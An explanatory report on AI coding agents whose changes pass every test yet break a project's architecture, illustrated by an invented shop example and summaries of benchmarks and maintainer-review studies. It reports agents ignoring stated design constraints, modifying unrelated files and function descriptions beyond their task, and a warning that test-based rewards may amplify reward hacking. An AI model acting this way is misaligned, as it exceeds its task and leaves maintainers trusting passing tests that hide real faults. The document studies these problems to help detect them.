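# Detecting AI agent changes that pass every test but break a system's design

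## What a locally correct but globally wrong change is

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a software project's repository, edits its files and runs commands to complete a task. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) gives Claude Code, GitHub Copilot Workspace and Cursor as examples, and notes that such tools have shifted developers' work from writing code towards specifying and reviewing it. An agent usually delivers its work as a pull request, a proposed change that somebody reviews before it joins the main code.

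Most of the checks a pull request goes through before it joins the main code are local, meaning they look at one change or one function alone. A unit test runs a function on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected value. A type check confirms that each call passes the kind of value the function accepts. A reviewer reads the diff, the list of lines that the change adds and removes. Accepting code because it passes its tests, without examining how it gets its result, is called outcome-based verification. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* that three standard benchmarks for code-writing models, HumanEval, MBPP and SWE-bench, score only whether tests pass.

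A change can pass every test and still be wrong for the system it joins. Any sizeable software system has an architecture, which gives each part a separate job and sets rules for how the parts may use one another. A change is locally correct but globally wrong when it does what was asked but breaks those rules.

### Rules about a whole system

Design intent is the structure that the people responsible for a system want it to have, whether or not anyone has written it down. It constrains how a person or agent should build a change. These design constraints are specific to the project and range from naming conventions to the structure of the whole program.

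Many of these constraints concern dependencies. One part of a program depends on another when it needs that part to work, typically because it imports or calls it. A layering rule fixes which parts may use which others. *Systematically reviewing the layered architectural pattern principles* (Belle, El Boussaidi and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to work by Edsger Dijkstra in 1968. In strict layering, each layer may use only the layer directly beneath it. Relaxed layering lets a layer use anything lower down, usually for speed or flexibility. When code skips a layer under the strict form, the literature calls this a skip-call violation or layer bridging. Such violations are common, and an empirical study cited in the review found a great many of them but hardly any upward calls. Little stops a programmer from skipping a layer, because no modern programming language has a "layer" construct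 that a compiler could enforce.

An architectural invariant is a statement about the whole system that every change must keep true. The developers of rust-analyzer, a program that code editors use to analyze Rust code, list a couple of dozen in a public document. For example, the parser must never fail and must always return a result with a list of errors. Only one component may refer to the protocol through which editors connect, and the component that holds the input files must not refer to file paths. The developers warn that their invariants often concern things "deliberately absent in the source code". These are hard to learn by reading the code, because someone who finds no file paths in a component cannot tell whether they are forbidden or just unused.

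### An invented example: the shop

Take an online shop, invented for the purpose, with four modules. `web` builds the pages, `service` holds the business logic, `data` handles the database, and `audit` keeps a log. The people who run the shop intend these dependencies and no others:

- `web` uses `service`
- `service` uses `data`
- `data` uses `audit`
- `service` uses `audit` (nobody has built this one yet)

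The list matches neither textbook form of layering, because `service` may bypass `data` and use `audit` directly, but `web` may not bypass `service` to use `data`. The rule is therefore the list of permitted pairs.

The shop also has an invariant that the system must log every database read. Each query function in `data` fetches rows and calls `audit` to log the read. These functions use a raw database connection, which any module can also import.

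Somebody now asks a coding agent to speed up the product page. The agent finds that the page spends most of its time waiting for the database, so it adds an in-memory cache of recently fetched products to `web`. When a product is not in the cache, the new code opens `data`'s raw connection and fetches the row itself. The page also has to show a price, so the agent writes a short function that turns 1250 cents into "€12.50", although `service` already has a function that does this. The page gets faster, the pull request is short and readable, and all tests pass.

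The change has three faults. First, it bypasses a layer by making `web` depend on `data`, a pair that is not on the list. If the maintainers of `data` rename a column, they will break the product page, which is in a module they had no reason to check.

The change also breaks an invariant. The query functions call `audit`, but the cache bypasses them, so the reads that fill the cache leave no entry in the log.

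The last fault is a duplicated component. The shop has two price formatters, which produce the same output today. When the shop starts to show prices with tax included, somebody will change the formatter in `service`, and the product page will keep showing prices without tax. Ma and colleagues say more generally that people must make every fix to duplicated components twice, and that the copies diverge when they don't.

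The same few lines bypass a layer and break an invariant, but these are separate faults. If the agent had called the query functions from `web`, it would have skipped a layer but kept the log complete. A new function inside `data` that used the raw connection without logging would respect the layers but leave the log incomplete. The cache itself is harmless, and it would have sped up the page about as much if the agent had put it on top of a function in `service`.

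Real projects have rules of the same kind. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) examines the instructions for coding agents working on Microsoft's VS Code editor, one of which forbids a component from using another component's storage keys to change it. In one scenario, an agent that has to save user preferences finds that another component already stores related settings, and reads and writes them directly. In another, the agent puts a utility for file paths next to the code that calls it, although the layered design requires it in the foundation layer. Both scenarios are illustrations that Sharma built from the instruction file and from probing conversations with a model, not recorded incidents.

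*Theory of Code Space* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents understand a codebase, uses three types of planted constraint: one module must not import another, a module may reach another only through a given interface, and data must pass through validation before it reaches a given point. The shop's cache breaks a rule of each type, though in its case the third rule requires logging instead of validation.

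### Why local checks miss the faults

A test runs the code on some input and checks the result. Suppose the shop has a test that loads the product page and looks for the right price. It passes because the agent's formatter is correct. Another test calls a query function and confirms that a log entry appears. It passes because the agent never touched that function. A timing test passes by a wide margin. Nothing is wrong with these tests, but they don't show whether the page reads through the raw connection or through `service`, because the page looks the same either way. Running every line of the new code in tests would not change this.

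Each of these faults concerns the system as a whole. Whether `web` depends on `data` is a property of the dependency graph, which has a node for each module and an arrow for each use of one module by another. The new formatter is fine on its own, but it duplicates one in a file that the agent did not edit. The logging rule applies to every path that execution can take from a request to the database. Tests can confirm that some of those paths call `audit`, but the agent's change opened a new path, and no test covers it because nobody knew that it would exist.

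A test could catch this case by loading the page and counting log entries. It would have to start with an empty cache, because if the product is already cached, no read takes place and even a correctly built cache logs nothing, so the test would reject good code. The test would also cover only that one page.

Reviewing the diff has a different weakness, which is that a diff shows only the lines that changed. It doesn't include the formatter in `service`, which wasn't changed, or the missing log call, which was never written. A reviewer who knows the design well will probably notice that `web` imports something from `data`, but that depends on the reviewer's memory, and Sharma argues that agents can produce edits faster than people can review them.

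Eden and Kazman (2003), in *On the Definitions of Architecture, Design, and Implementation*, gave the problem a general form. They represent a program as a model: a set of elements, such as classes and methods, together with the relations between them, such as which method calls which. A model *n* subsumes a model *m* if *n* contains everything in *m*, and possibly more. Their locality criterion is then:

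> A statement is local if, whenever it is true in a model *m*, it is also true in every model that subsumes *m*.

A local statement therefore survives any addition to the program. Eden and Kazman's example is the Factory Method, a common design pattern in which each of several classes has a method that creates one kind of object. If a program contains an instance of the pattern, it still contains it after somebody adds a thousand unrelated classes. Layering behaves differently. They write the rule, in its relaxed form, as

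> for all *x* and *y*: if *x* depends on *y*, then layer(*x*) ≥ layer(*y*)

with the companion condition that every element belongs to exactly one layer. To prove that this is non-local, they take a program that obeys it and add a single element that belongs to no layer. The old code has not changed, and the statement is now false. Eden (2024), in a talk to an international standards group, put the result in a phrase: architectural statements are "those a program can violate by growing".

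The shop's rules all have this form. Every dependency is on the list, every read leaves a log entry, every job has one function that does it. One new piece of code anywhere can make any of them false. A unit test records something much more particular, namely that this function gives this output for this input, and a cache in another module leaves that as true as it was before. So the test suite stays green while the program grows, whatever the growth does to the design. (The fit is looser for the logging rule, since Eden and Kazman's models hold only the structure of a program, and whether a read goes unlogged can depend on what happens while the program runs.)

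What a check examines matters much more than which tool runs it. The rust-analyzer developers run their code invariant checks as ordinary tests, with the same command as their other tests. A program that loads the whole codebase and inspects its imports can immediately report that `web` depends on `data`, if someone has specified which dependencies the design permits.

### Erosion and drift

One pull request like this will not ruin a system, but an accumulation of them might. In *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture*, Perry and Wolf (1992) give two reasons that systems become brittle, or increasingly hard to change gracefully. Architectural erosion comes from violating the architecture, which they compare to removing load-bearing walls. Architectural drift comes from insensitivity to the architecture. Drift seldom leads to disaster, but it makes the system less coherent, its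 form less clear, and the whole harder to adapt.

Under this distinction, the shop's bypassed layer and unlogged reads count as erosion. The second formatter is closer to drift, since no stated rule forbids it. Perry and Wolf also observed that drift leads to erosion, because an obscure architecture is easier to violate. This looks like a danger with agents, since Sharma notes that they often imitate nearby patterns, even where those conflict with the documented standard. The next agent to open the shop's code will find two formatters and two ways to read the database, and nothing in the code will show which ones the owners want.

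Later authors have not kept the terms distinct. *Architectural Degradation* (Ahmad, Su and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 108 studies and found erosion, decay, aging and degradation used for much the same thing. The most useful definition of architecture erosion is the growing gap between the intended architecture and the code, caused by changes that violate the design. *Understanding software architecture erosion* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 73 studies, reserves the term for a downward trend, so a rule broken for one or two versions is not yet erosion. It also defines the intended architecture as the one people want now, which may differ from the one in the original documents.

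The second qualification matters when judging a particular change. If the shop's owners decide that the product page is important enough for `web` to read from `data` directly, the design intent has changed and the arrow is no longer a fault. Eden and Kazman accept such exceptions, but insist that people call attention to them and analyse them closely. Nobody did that for the agent's cache. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites an argument by Konrad and colleagues that agents now make architectural decisions that nobody reviews, and the cache is a small example.

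Li and colleagues also describe an "incubation period", in which a system still performs well although its internal structure has eroded. For example, the shop's log might be incomplete for a year before anyone needs it.

### How an agent comes to make such a change

An agent can make such a change without meaning harm. According to Anthropic's documentation, each Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one time. Project instruction files written by people and the agent's own notes carry over from earlier sessions. If neither includes the rule that all reads must go through the query functions, the agent must rely on the code it happens to open. It may open `web` and the file with the raw connection but never look at `audit`. Even if it reads a query function and sees the log call, nothing marks that call as required.

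A new human colleague would be in the same position on the first day. Ahmad and colleagues list poor documentation and lost knowledge among the causes of degradation, a subject whose literature goes back to 1992, long before coding agents. But the colleague remembers the rule after being corrected once, while an agent has to be given it every time. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* describes how best to convey architectural intent to agents as a question that is still open.

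An agent can also make such a change when it has the knowledge to avoid it. Sharma separates cases in which the rule is absent or too vague to apply from cases in which the rule is clear and the agent's change violates it anyway, and suggests that models can give too much weight to nearby code and to finishing the current task. Anthropic says that the model treats instruction files as context, not as enforced settings. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, each step of a task started in a fresh session. The agents opened nearly all the relevant functions from their own earlier steps but still failed to call some of them, although the task text listed these functions and encouraged their reuse.

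Nobody can tell from the repository alone whether the agent never saw the logging rule or read it and went ahead anyway, because the cache looks the same either way. If the agent never saw the rule, somebody has to write it down. If it read the rule and went ahead, the shop needs a check that runs regardless of what the agent has read.

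## What passing tests says about a change's design

The shop's test suite runs regardless of what the agent has read, and the cache passed it. If changes that pass tests usually respect the design too, a maintainer could treat a passing run as fair evidence that a change works and respects the design. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 checked this by counting how many passing changes broke the project's other rules.

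### How a benchmark grades a change

Most of these studies build on SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real issues in open-source projects and the pull requests that resolved them. The agent gets the text of an issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and edits files until it decides it has finished. A grading program then runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the human fix, so they show whether the agent solved the problem. The pass-to-pass tests passed before the change and must still pass, so they show whether the agent broke something that used to work. The agent's change, or patch, succeeds if every test in both groups passes.

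The tests written for the fix are hidden tests, which the agent never sees. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) explains that the grading program adds them only after the agent has stopped. In that paper's setup, the program first discards any edits the agent made to the same test files, so the agent cannot pass by weakening the tests.

Hidden tests can still be too weak. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an audit that added tests to SWE-bench and found 36 tasks with too few tests and 345 patches wrongly labelled as passing. Tests that an agent chooses to run are even weaker evidence. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined the first passing test in 893 runs by the model Qwen3.6-27B. In about half of the runs, the agent had picked the file or module that holds the hidden tests, yet 28% of the patches from those runs still failed the hidden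 tests.

More behavioral tests would help catch patches that don't work, because such patches will misbehave on some input. But no number of these tests can expose a design fault if the patch behaves correctly on every input, as it may.

Test results also serve as a training signal. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many tasks, a program such as a test suite scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If tests are the only reward, two patches that pass the same tests earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour a cache on top of `service` over one that reads the database from `web`. The August 2025 *Research Update* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, suggests that AI systems trained this way will probably do better on work that a program can score than on work that it can't. It also warns that optimising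 for such scores may amplify reward hacking, where a model earns the reward without doing what its developers wanted. METR did not test either idea, and it added that language models might be able to provide a reward for the qualities that tests miss, if they turn out to be good judges of them.

### Constraints taken from code reviews

*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares test results with design. Projects rarely write down their design constraints, but reviewers state them when they object to a pull request, so the paper's benchmark, SWE-SHIELD, takes its constraints from old code reviews.

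A language model reads each review discussion, six comments at a time, and extracts every suggestion and the reason for it. A program checks whether the lines under discussion changed afterwards, and a model checks whether the change carried out the suggestion. The model then merges suggestions about the same problem into one constraint, which lists the acceptable solutions and the conditions under which each applies. This produced 10,885 constraints. Two developers checked a sample of 374 and found 90% valid.

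Constraints were then linked to benchmark issues, either because they came from the review of the pull request that fixed the issue or because they came from elsewhere in the project and resembled the fix in meaning. Annotators checked all 2,458 proposed links and kept 1,787, which cover 495 issues in six projects. Django and SymPy come from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. Ansible, Teleport, Flipt and Open Library come from SWE-bench Pro, which is harder, with fixes that average 198 changed lines compared with 13 in Verified.

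One Django issue shows what tests can miss. Some database queries returned duplicates, and a developer added a call to `distinct()`, which tells the database to drop repeated rows, to remove them. The patch passed every test and the project accepted it. Developers later reverted it after noticing that `distinct()` did not handle the duplicates correctly on PostgreSQL, one of the databases Django applications use. The issue then stayed open for nearly ten years, until the reviewers of a new pull request compared three solutions and chose `Exists()` instead. When Yu and colleagues gave the issue to Live-SWE-agent, an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro, it also added `distinct()`, and its patch passed all of SWE-bench's tests.

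This is a mixed case, since the patch misbehaves on PostgreSQL and a test on that database could have caught it. Other constraints in the benchmark are closer to the shop's second price formatter. One requires a patch to reuse the project's existing minimum and maximum functions, but a patch with its own versions may behave identically.

Yu and colleagues tested seven combinations of agent and model. A patch satisfies the design if it meets every constraint that applies to it, violates the design if it breaks at least one, and is neutral if none applies. Three language models vote on each constraint, and human experts agreed with the outcome in 81% of the cases they checked. The results on the easier set, in percent of all patches, were:

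| Agent and model | Passed tests | Satisfied | Violated | Neutral | Listed as "pass and violate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingxi-v1.5, Kimi-K2 | 70.3 | 32.6 | 43.4 | 24.0 | 44.6 |
| Sonar Foundation Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.8 | 39.2 | 36.7 | 24.2 | 43.8 |
| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.0 | 42.8 | 36.2 | 21.0 | 42.4 |

The agents passed the tests on about three quarters of the issues but satisfied the design on only 33 to 43%. On the harder set, where SWE-agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi-K2, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pass rates fell to between 13 and 43%, but the share that satisfied the design did not fall, ranging from 39 to 50%.

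The last column overstates violations. In every row it is larger than the total share of patches that violated the design, which is impossible if its label is correct. The numbers add up only if the column includes every passing patch that did not satisfy the design, even the neutral ones. The true share of patches that passed the tests and violated the design must lie between that column minus all the neutral patches and the total share of violations. For Live-SWE-agent, that is between 21 and 36% of all its patches. Even 21% of all its patches is more than a quarter of those that passed.

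Yu and colleagues also measured how closely the two outcomes go together, using a statistic called Cramér's V. For a table with two rows and two columns it is

> V = √(χ² / n)

where *n* is the number of patches and χ² measures how far the counts in the table depart from what they would be if the outcomes were unrelated. V is 0 when knowing one outcome says nothing about the other, and 1 when it settles the other completely. The highest value for any agent was 0.12, and none of the seven differed significantly from zero. In plainer terms, 45% of Live-SWE-agent's passing patches satisfied the design, and so did 36% of its failing ones. For SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro the order was reversed, with 35% of passing patches and 42% of failing ones.

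The paper's text excludes neutral patches from this calculation, but the published values can be reproduced only by including them and counting them as violations. V therefore compares passing the tests with satisfying the design, which requires that at least one constraint applies and that the patch meets all those that do. A neutral patch doesn't satisfy the design in this sense, even though it violates nothing. Errors by the judging models would also make any real link look weaker. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that a passing patch is probably well designed.

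Choosing a better model helped less with design than with function. On the harder set, the best and worst models were 29 points apart in pass rate but only 11 points apart in the share of patches that satisfied the design. Of the 377 different constraints broken by at least one of the four models, 35 were broken by all four.

Yu and colleagues gave each agent the constraints for its issue and asked it to revise its first patch, which helped somewhat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved the most, with its violation rate falling from 37.15% to 30.80%. No agent's violation rate fell below 30%, and every agent except the one running on GPT-5 passed fewer tests after revising. Given the constraint about the minimum and maximum functions, the agent called the existing versions in its revised patch but in some cases still used its own code.

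The study does not report how often human patches break the same constraints. Yu and colleagues noticed that some of the developers' own accepted fixes do not fully comply with them, so part of the violation rate may reflect how strict the constraints are.

### Constraints that a test can check

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also collected constraints from code reviews, but kept only those that a program can check by running the code, so that it could grade changes without a language model. One constraint comes from Pydantic, a Python library for validating data. A contributor had added a feature by changing a public data format, and a reviewer objected that this would break other people's code and suggested a new parameter instead. One test can check that the feature works, and another that code written for the old format still runs.

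To create a task, He and colleagues looked for a different project where the same constraint makes sense and planted a bug there. Each task has separate hidden tests for functionality and for the constraint. It also has two reference patches. One passes both sets of tests, and the other fixes the bug but breaks the constraint, which shows that a working fix doesn't necessarily follow the constraint. The benchmark has 303 such tasks in 75 Python projects.

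GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the much older GPT-4o-mini attempted the tasks. They produced 644 patches that passed the functional tests, and 221 of these (34%) broke the constraint, although the agent had received it in writing. GPT-5.5 did best, breaking it in 67 of 227 passing patches (30%), but that rate rose to 45% when He and colleagues left the constraint out of the task. Stating the constraint therefore helped much more than in SWE-SHIELD. All four models fixed slightly or noticeably fewer bugs when given the constraint, though with a single run per task some of this could be chance.

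He and colleagues chose every task so that a natural fix could break its constraint, so the 34% is not an estimate for everyday work. Their constraints also cover only some kinds of design rule. Half of the tasks concern how code reports errors, which an ordinary test could have covered. Such a benchmark could include the shop's logging rule but not the rule that `web` must not use `data`. Still, one of the harder categories for the three stronger models required a fix general enough to cover more than the reported failure. GPT-5.5 complied in 63% of its working patches there, and the other two in about half of theirs. He and colleagues attribute this to narrow patches, which can repair the reported failure and leave the same problem elsewhere.

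### What maintainers would accept

Another approach is to ask a project's maintainers whether they would merge the change. METR first tried this in the August 2025 study. It gave 18 real issues from two large JavaScript and Python projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis, to an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed all the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and two had other code quality problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing pull request. The sample is tiny, and much of the work needed to fix these pull requests has little to do with architecture.

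The larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, followed in March 2026. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 pull requests that AI agents had written for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each pull request. They accepted it or asked for changes, and gave a main reason for each rejection.

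Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so METR mixed in 47 human pull requests that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided every acceptance rate by this figure, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time scored 50%. Averaged over the five models, the acceptance rate was about 24 points lower than the test pass rate after this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the pull requests that pass the tests.

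Not all of that gap comes from bad design. Maintainers could choose between three reasons for rejecting a change: it did not do its job, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. The first two are functional failures that the benchmark's tests missed. Poor quality included verbose code and bad style as well as departures from the project's standards, so METR's figures do not show how many rejections were for design faults such as a bypassed layer. The mix of reasons also varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

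METR's main caveat is that the agents could not revise their first attempt after feedback, whereas human contributors normally do. It does not claim that agents are incapable of mergeable work, and it thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The review was also unusual because maintainers could not run the project's automatic checks, and METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. But the gap is informative as it stands for anyone deciding whether to accept an agent's first submission, because they are in much the same position as these maintainers.

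METR also found that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, by nearly ten points a year. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference mostly disappears when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at their release.

### When the design is part of the task

Most of the design constraints in the SWE-bench studies were unwritten. Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) stated theirs explicitly in *Constraint Decay* and studied the effect of adding more. Their agents built the server side of a web application from scratch. All 80 tasks use the same API contract, which fixes the requests the server must answer and the form of the answers, so the same tests apply to every solution. The tasks differ in which of eight web frameworks they use and in how much of the structure is fixed.

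There are four levels, L0 to L3. At L0 the agent must use a given framework but can organize the code as it likes. Higher levels add structural requirements. In one sequence of tasks, L1 requires a "clean architecture", which separates the code into layers; L2 adds a PostgreSQL database; and L3 adds an object-relational mapper, a library that translates between database rows and objects in the program.

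Dente and colleagues graded the results in two ways. Tests sent requests to the finished server and checked the answers. Three static verifiers, which inspect code without running it, checked the lines the agent had added against the structural requirements. A solution that failed any applicable verifier scored zero, however well the server worked.

From L0 to L3, the share of checks passed by the more capable combinations of agent and model fell by an average of 30 points, or about 40% of their starting score. Dente and colleagues kept the 30-point figure in their October 2026 conference version. Losses ranged from 17 points for MiniMax-M2.5 to 45 for Qwen3-Coder-Next, both with the OpenHands agent. The study also covered GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2, Kimi-K2.5 and some weaker models, a few of which ended close to zero. Dente and colleagues warn that the exact size of the drop is uncertain because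 results varied widely.

As the design rules piled up, the agents mostly kept to the structure they were given but wrote servers that worked less well. Without the verifiers, the average drop is still 28 points. Among the failed runs that Dente and colleagues classified, violated constraints accounted for 1% with Qwen3-Coder-Next and none with MiniMax-M2.5. About 70% of the failures were logic errors, often in database queries. The researchers also compared pairs of tasks that differed in one requirement, and found that PostgreSQL lowered scores by 19 points, the clean architecture by 9, and the mappers by almost nothing. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* treats the study as a challenge to the idea that more architectural structure always helps an agent.

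The ordinary tests caught most of the damage here. The requirements were few and explicit, and a program could check each one. In an existing project, an agent has to work out the rules from the code. Dente and colleagues tested this by removing features from finished applications and asking agents to rebuild them, in 20 tasks. GPT-5.2 got everything right in 50 to 55% of the tasks, depending on the agent, and the other models did so in fewer than half. The experiment can't show how much of the difficulty came from the structure.

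*ANCHOR* (2026) has tasks with many more requirements. Agents met every requirement in about 10% of tasks with the smallest sets of linked requirements (8 to 16) and in about 3 to 4% of tasks with the largest (29 to 46). Some decline is unavoidable when success means meeting every requirement. If an agent had a 90% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, it would meet all of 12 in 28% of tasks and all of 37 in 2%. An agent can therefore score low on complete compliance even if it follows most of its instructions. But complete compliance is what matters to a maintainer who needs every rule to hold, and real projects often have many rules. In failed cases where one requirement should have taken priority, the agents tended to choose the most direct functional fix and neglect that requirement.

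### Changes that nobody asked for

An agent may also change things unrelated to its task. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) checked for this with about 7,400 small tasks, such as completing one function, moving a function to another file or running a piece of code. Its eleven measures were based on the agent's logs and on comparisons of the repository before and after each task. The agents were OpenHands, smolagents and Agno, each with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B, as well as Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

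When the task was to fill in a function, OpenHands with GPT-5 changed the function's existing description in 59% of cases, while Claude Code did so in 2%. When tasks involved moving or deleting files, agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of cases. A test of the requested function would not reveal either kind of change. The most common fault was reading the wrong set of files. Depending on the agent and the type of task, 18.5 to 98.5% of runs either missed a file that the agent needed to inspect or opened files that were not required. This measure combines two different faults, and only missing a needed file explains how an agent overlooks an existing function or a caller that its change will break. Results for the same model differed greatly between agents, so the tools that an agent gives its model also matter.

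### Results on newer models

SWE-SHIELD, SWE-MISBEHAVIOR and both METR studies tested only models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models pass nearly all of the original test, SWE-bench Verified, which the model evaluation company Vals AI has archived. In Vals AI's results, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol pass about 97% of the tasks overall and at least 90% at every level of difficulty. With scores this high, the benchmark can hardly distinguish between the best models, and a pass is even less useful for telling one patch from another.

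Models that pass nearly every task on SWE-bench Verified can still fall well short of a stricter standard. Senior SWE-Bench (Snorkel AI, 2026) reports a "tasteful solve rate". In July 2026, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place at 34.7%, or 33 tasks each. Thirteen tasks were solved tastefully by all three models, and 55 by at least one. The gap between 97% and 35% does not measure the effect of design alone, because the two benchmarks use different tasks.

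Cognition designed FrontierCode to measure the maintainer's decision directly. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. The current version has 150 tasks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Its hidden tests check what the code does, and a list of criteria written by the maintainers also covers style and whether the patch follows the project's conventions. For each task, someone who knew the project had to write down those conventions before anyone could grade a patch against them.

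## Writing the design down as rules that can be checked

A program can check a change against a project's design only if someone has written the design in a form the program can read. This is easy for the shop, because its owners' intentions are already listed as four permitted pairs and one invariant. In a real project, whoever writes the rules has to gather them from several sources, none of them fully reliable.

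### Where to find the intended design

Architecture documents, the obvious place to look for rules, are often out of date. Ghimire and Damian, in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, cite a survey of 395 developers in which the documentation was mostly incomplete, informal and outdated. A system may also have several documents, and Keim, Corallo and colleagues warn in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Software Architecture Documentation Using Traceability Link Recovery* that these can contain inconsistent information.

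Some teams keep architectural decision records, short notes that each state one decision and the reasons for it. The reasons help people later judge whether an exception is harmless. But such records are rare in open-source projects. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (Su, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) adds that many violations of recorded decisions go unnoticed because projects lack systematic documentation and automatic detection.

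Review discussions contain rules that somebody cared about enough to enforce, and Yu and colleagues extracted thousands of constraints from them. But reviewers usually state a rule only when a change breaks it. If nobody has yet submitted a change that reads the shop's database without logging, the logging rule will probably not appear in any review.

The newest source of design rules is the project instruction file, or context file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. In a study cited by Ghimire and Damian, 68% of 2,303 such files mention architecture. Developers write these files as instructions, so they sometimes contain explicit bans, which are the easiest rules to check. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (Dong, Sampath and colleagues, 2025) examines 91 sets of such rules at one large technology company. One rule requires the agent to look through named helper files before it implements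 a common task, which might have prevented the shop's second price formatter. Another gives the patterns in the surrounding code priority over general style guides. That makes sense for naming, but an agent that applied it to structure would copy any design violations in that code.

Many context files are also poorly maintained. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) looked at 100 popular projects and found 62 files that repeated rules already enforced by a linter, a program that checks code for style and common mistakes. The paper also lists as a fault files that an agent's setup command generated and nobody has revised since.

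The code is never out of date, but it shows what people did, which may not be what they wanted. The rust-analyzer developers warned that it also cannot show what was left out on purpose. Another study that Ghimire and Damian cite searched the version history of three systems for likely violations, and only 54 to 63% of its alarms were correct.

### From a sentence to a rule

To check a rule about dependencies, a program needs to know which folders the rule covers, which targets the code in those folders must not import, and which exceptions apply. A sentence in a context file rarely gives all of this. Suppose the shop's file contains the line "Pages must never talk to the database directly." Somebody has to decide that "pages" means everything in `web`, that "the database" means the `data` module, and that "directly" means through an import. The shop's full design then becomes:

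| Code in | Must not import | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| `web` | `data`, `audit` | none |
| `service` | `web` | none |
| `data` | `web`, `service` | none |
| `audit` | `web`, `service`, `data` | none |
| any module | the raw database connection | the file of query functions in `data`; test code |

The rows for the four modules follow mechanically from the owners' list. The owners permit four of the twelve ordered pairs of modules, and these rows ban the other eight. The row for `web` alone catches the agent's cache.

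The row for the raw connection comes from the logging invariant. Because `service` may use `data`, code in `service` could otherwise import the raw connection and read the database without logging. With the row, unlogged reads can happen only in the file of query functions, where somebody still has to check that each function calls `audit`.

Most of the difficulty is in writing the exceptions. Tests often need the raw connection to fill a database with sample rows, so a rule without an exception for test code would raise false alarms. An exception for all of `data` would be too broad, because a new function there could then skip the log without breaking any rule.

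The table also doesn't cover modules added later. If somebody adds a module called `reports`, no row stops `web` from importing it or stops `reports` from importing `data`, so pages could reach the database through the new module. It is safer to list the permitted pairs and have the program reject all others. A new module then fails the check until somebody decides where it belongs in the design.

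A row of this kind can't ban the second price formatter, because the rule "every job has one function that does it" doesn't specify a folder or a forbidden target.

Before language models, people had to translate design rules by hand into a form that tools could check. Schröder and Riebisch (2018) complained that checking tools typically require their own rigid language, which takes expertise to read and may differ greatly from the terms a project uses. They proposed a controlled natural language, a restricted form of ordinary language that a program can process. A language model can now translate rules written in ordinary sentences, though not always correctly.

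### Rules that the code already breaks

Ghimire and Damian measured how often the rules in context files match the code. They started with 3,602 files from 3,346 open-source projects. A keyword filter picked out 1,645 sentences that might restrict a dependency, and a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, classified 357 of them as dependency rules. A program could check only 176 of these. Some of the others named parts of the system that match no folder. Splitting compound sentences and removing duplicates left 184 rules in 115 projects, and Ghimire reviewed each one by hand.

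Only about 3% of the projects had a dependency rule that the study could check. The filter may have missed rules in other forms, such as layer diagrams. Of the 184 rules, 126 restrict imports between parts of the same project, and 58 restrict which parts may use an external library.

An ordinary program then compared the code's import statements with each rule, starting with the code as it stood on the day somebody wrote the rule. It flagged 51 rules as already broken, and human reviewers confirmed 33 of them, or 18% of all 184 rules. Most of the 18 false alarms came from translations that got the sentence's meaning wrong or left out a stated exception. The reviewers also checked a sample of 40 rules that had passed and found that the code broke five of them, so the true share is probably above 18%.

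Of the 51 rules that the program reported as broken, 50 still had violations at the last commit in the study, although the typical project's history covered only 67 days. Only four rules held at first and failed later.

This differs from erosion because later changes rarely caused the violations. In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, every offending import was older than the project's first context file. These teams had written down the architecture they wanted, often in the middle of a migration. One team wrote in its file that the user-interface library Material UI was banned and being removed, and the number of offending imports fell from 132 to 74. Another team banned Go's standard JSON package from its business code, but that code imported the package in 107 places both when the rule was new and at the end.

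Context files were much more reliable about folder and file paths. Ghimire and Damian estimate that about 98% of these paths were correct.

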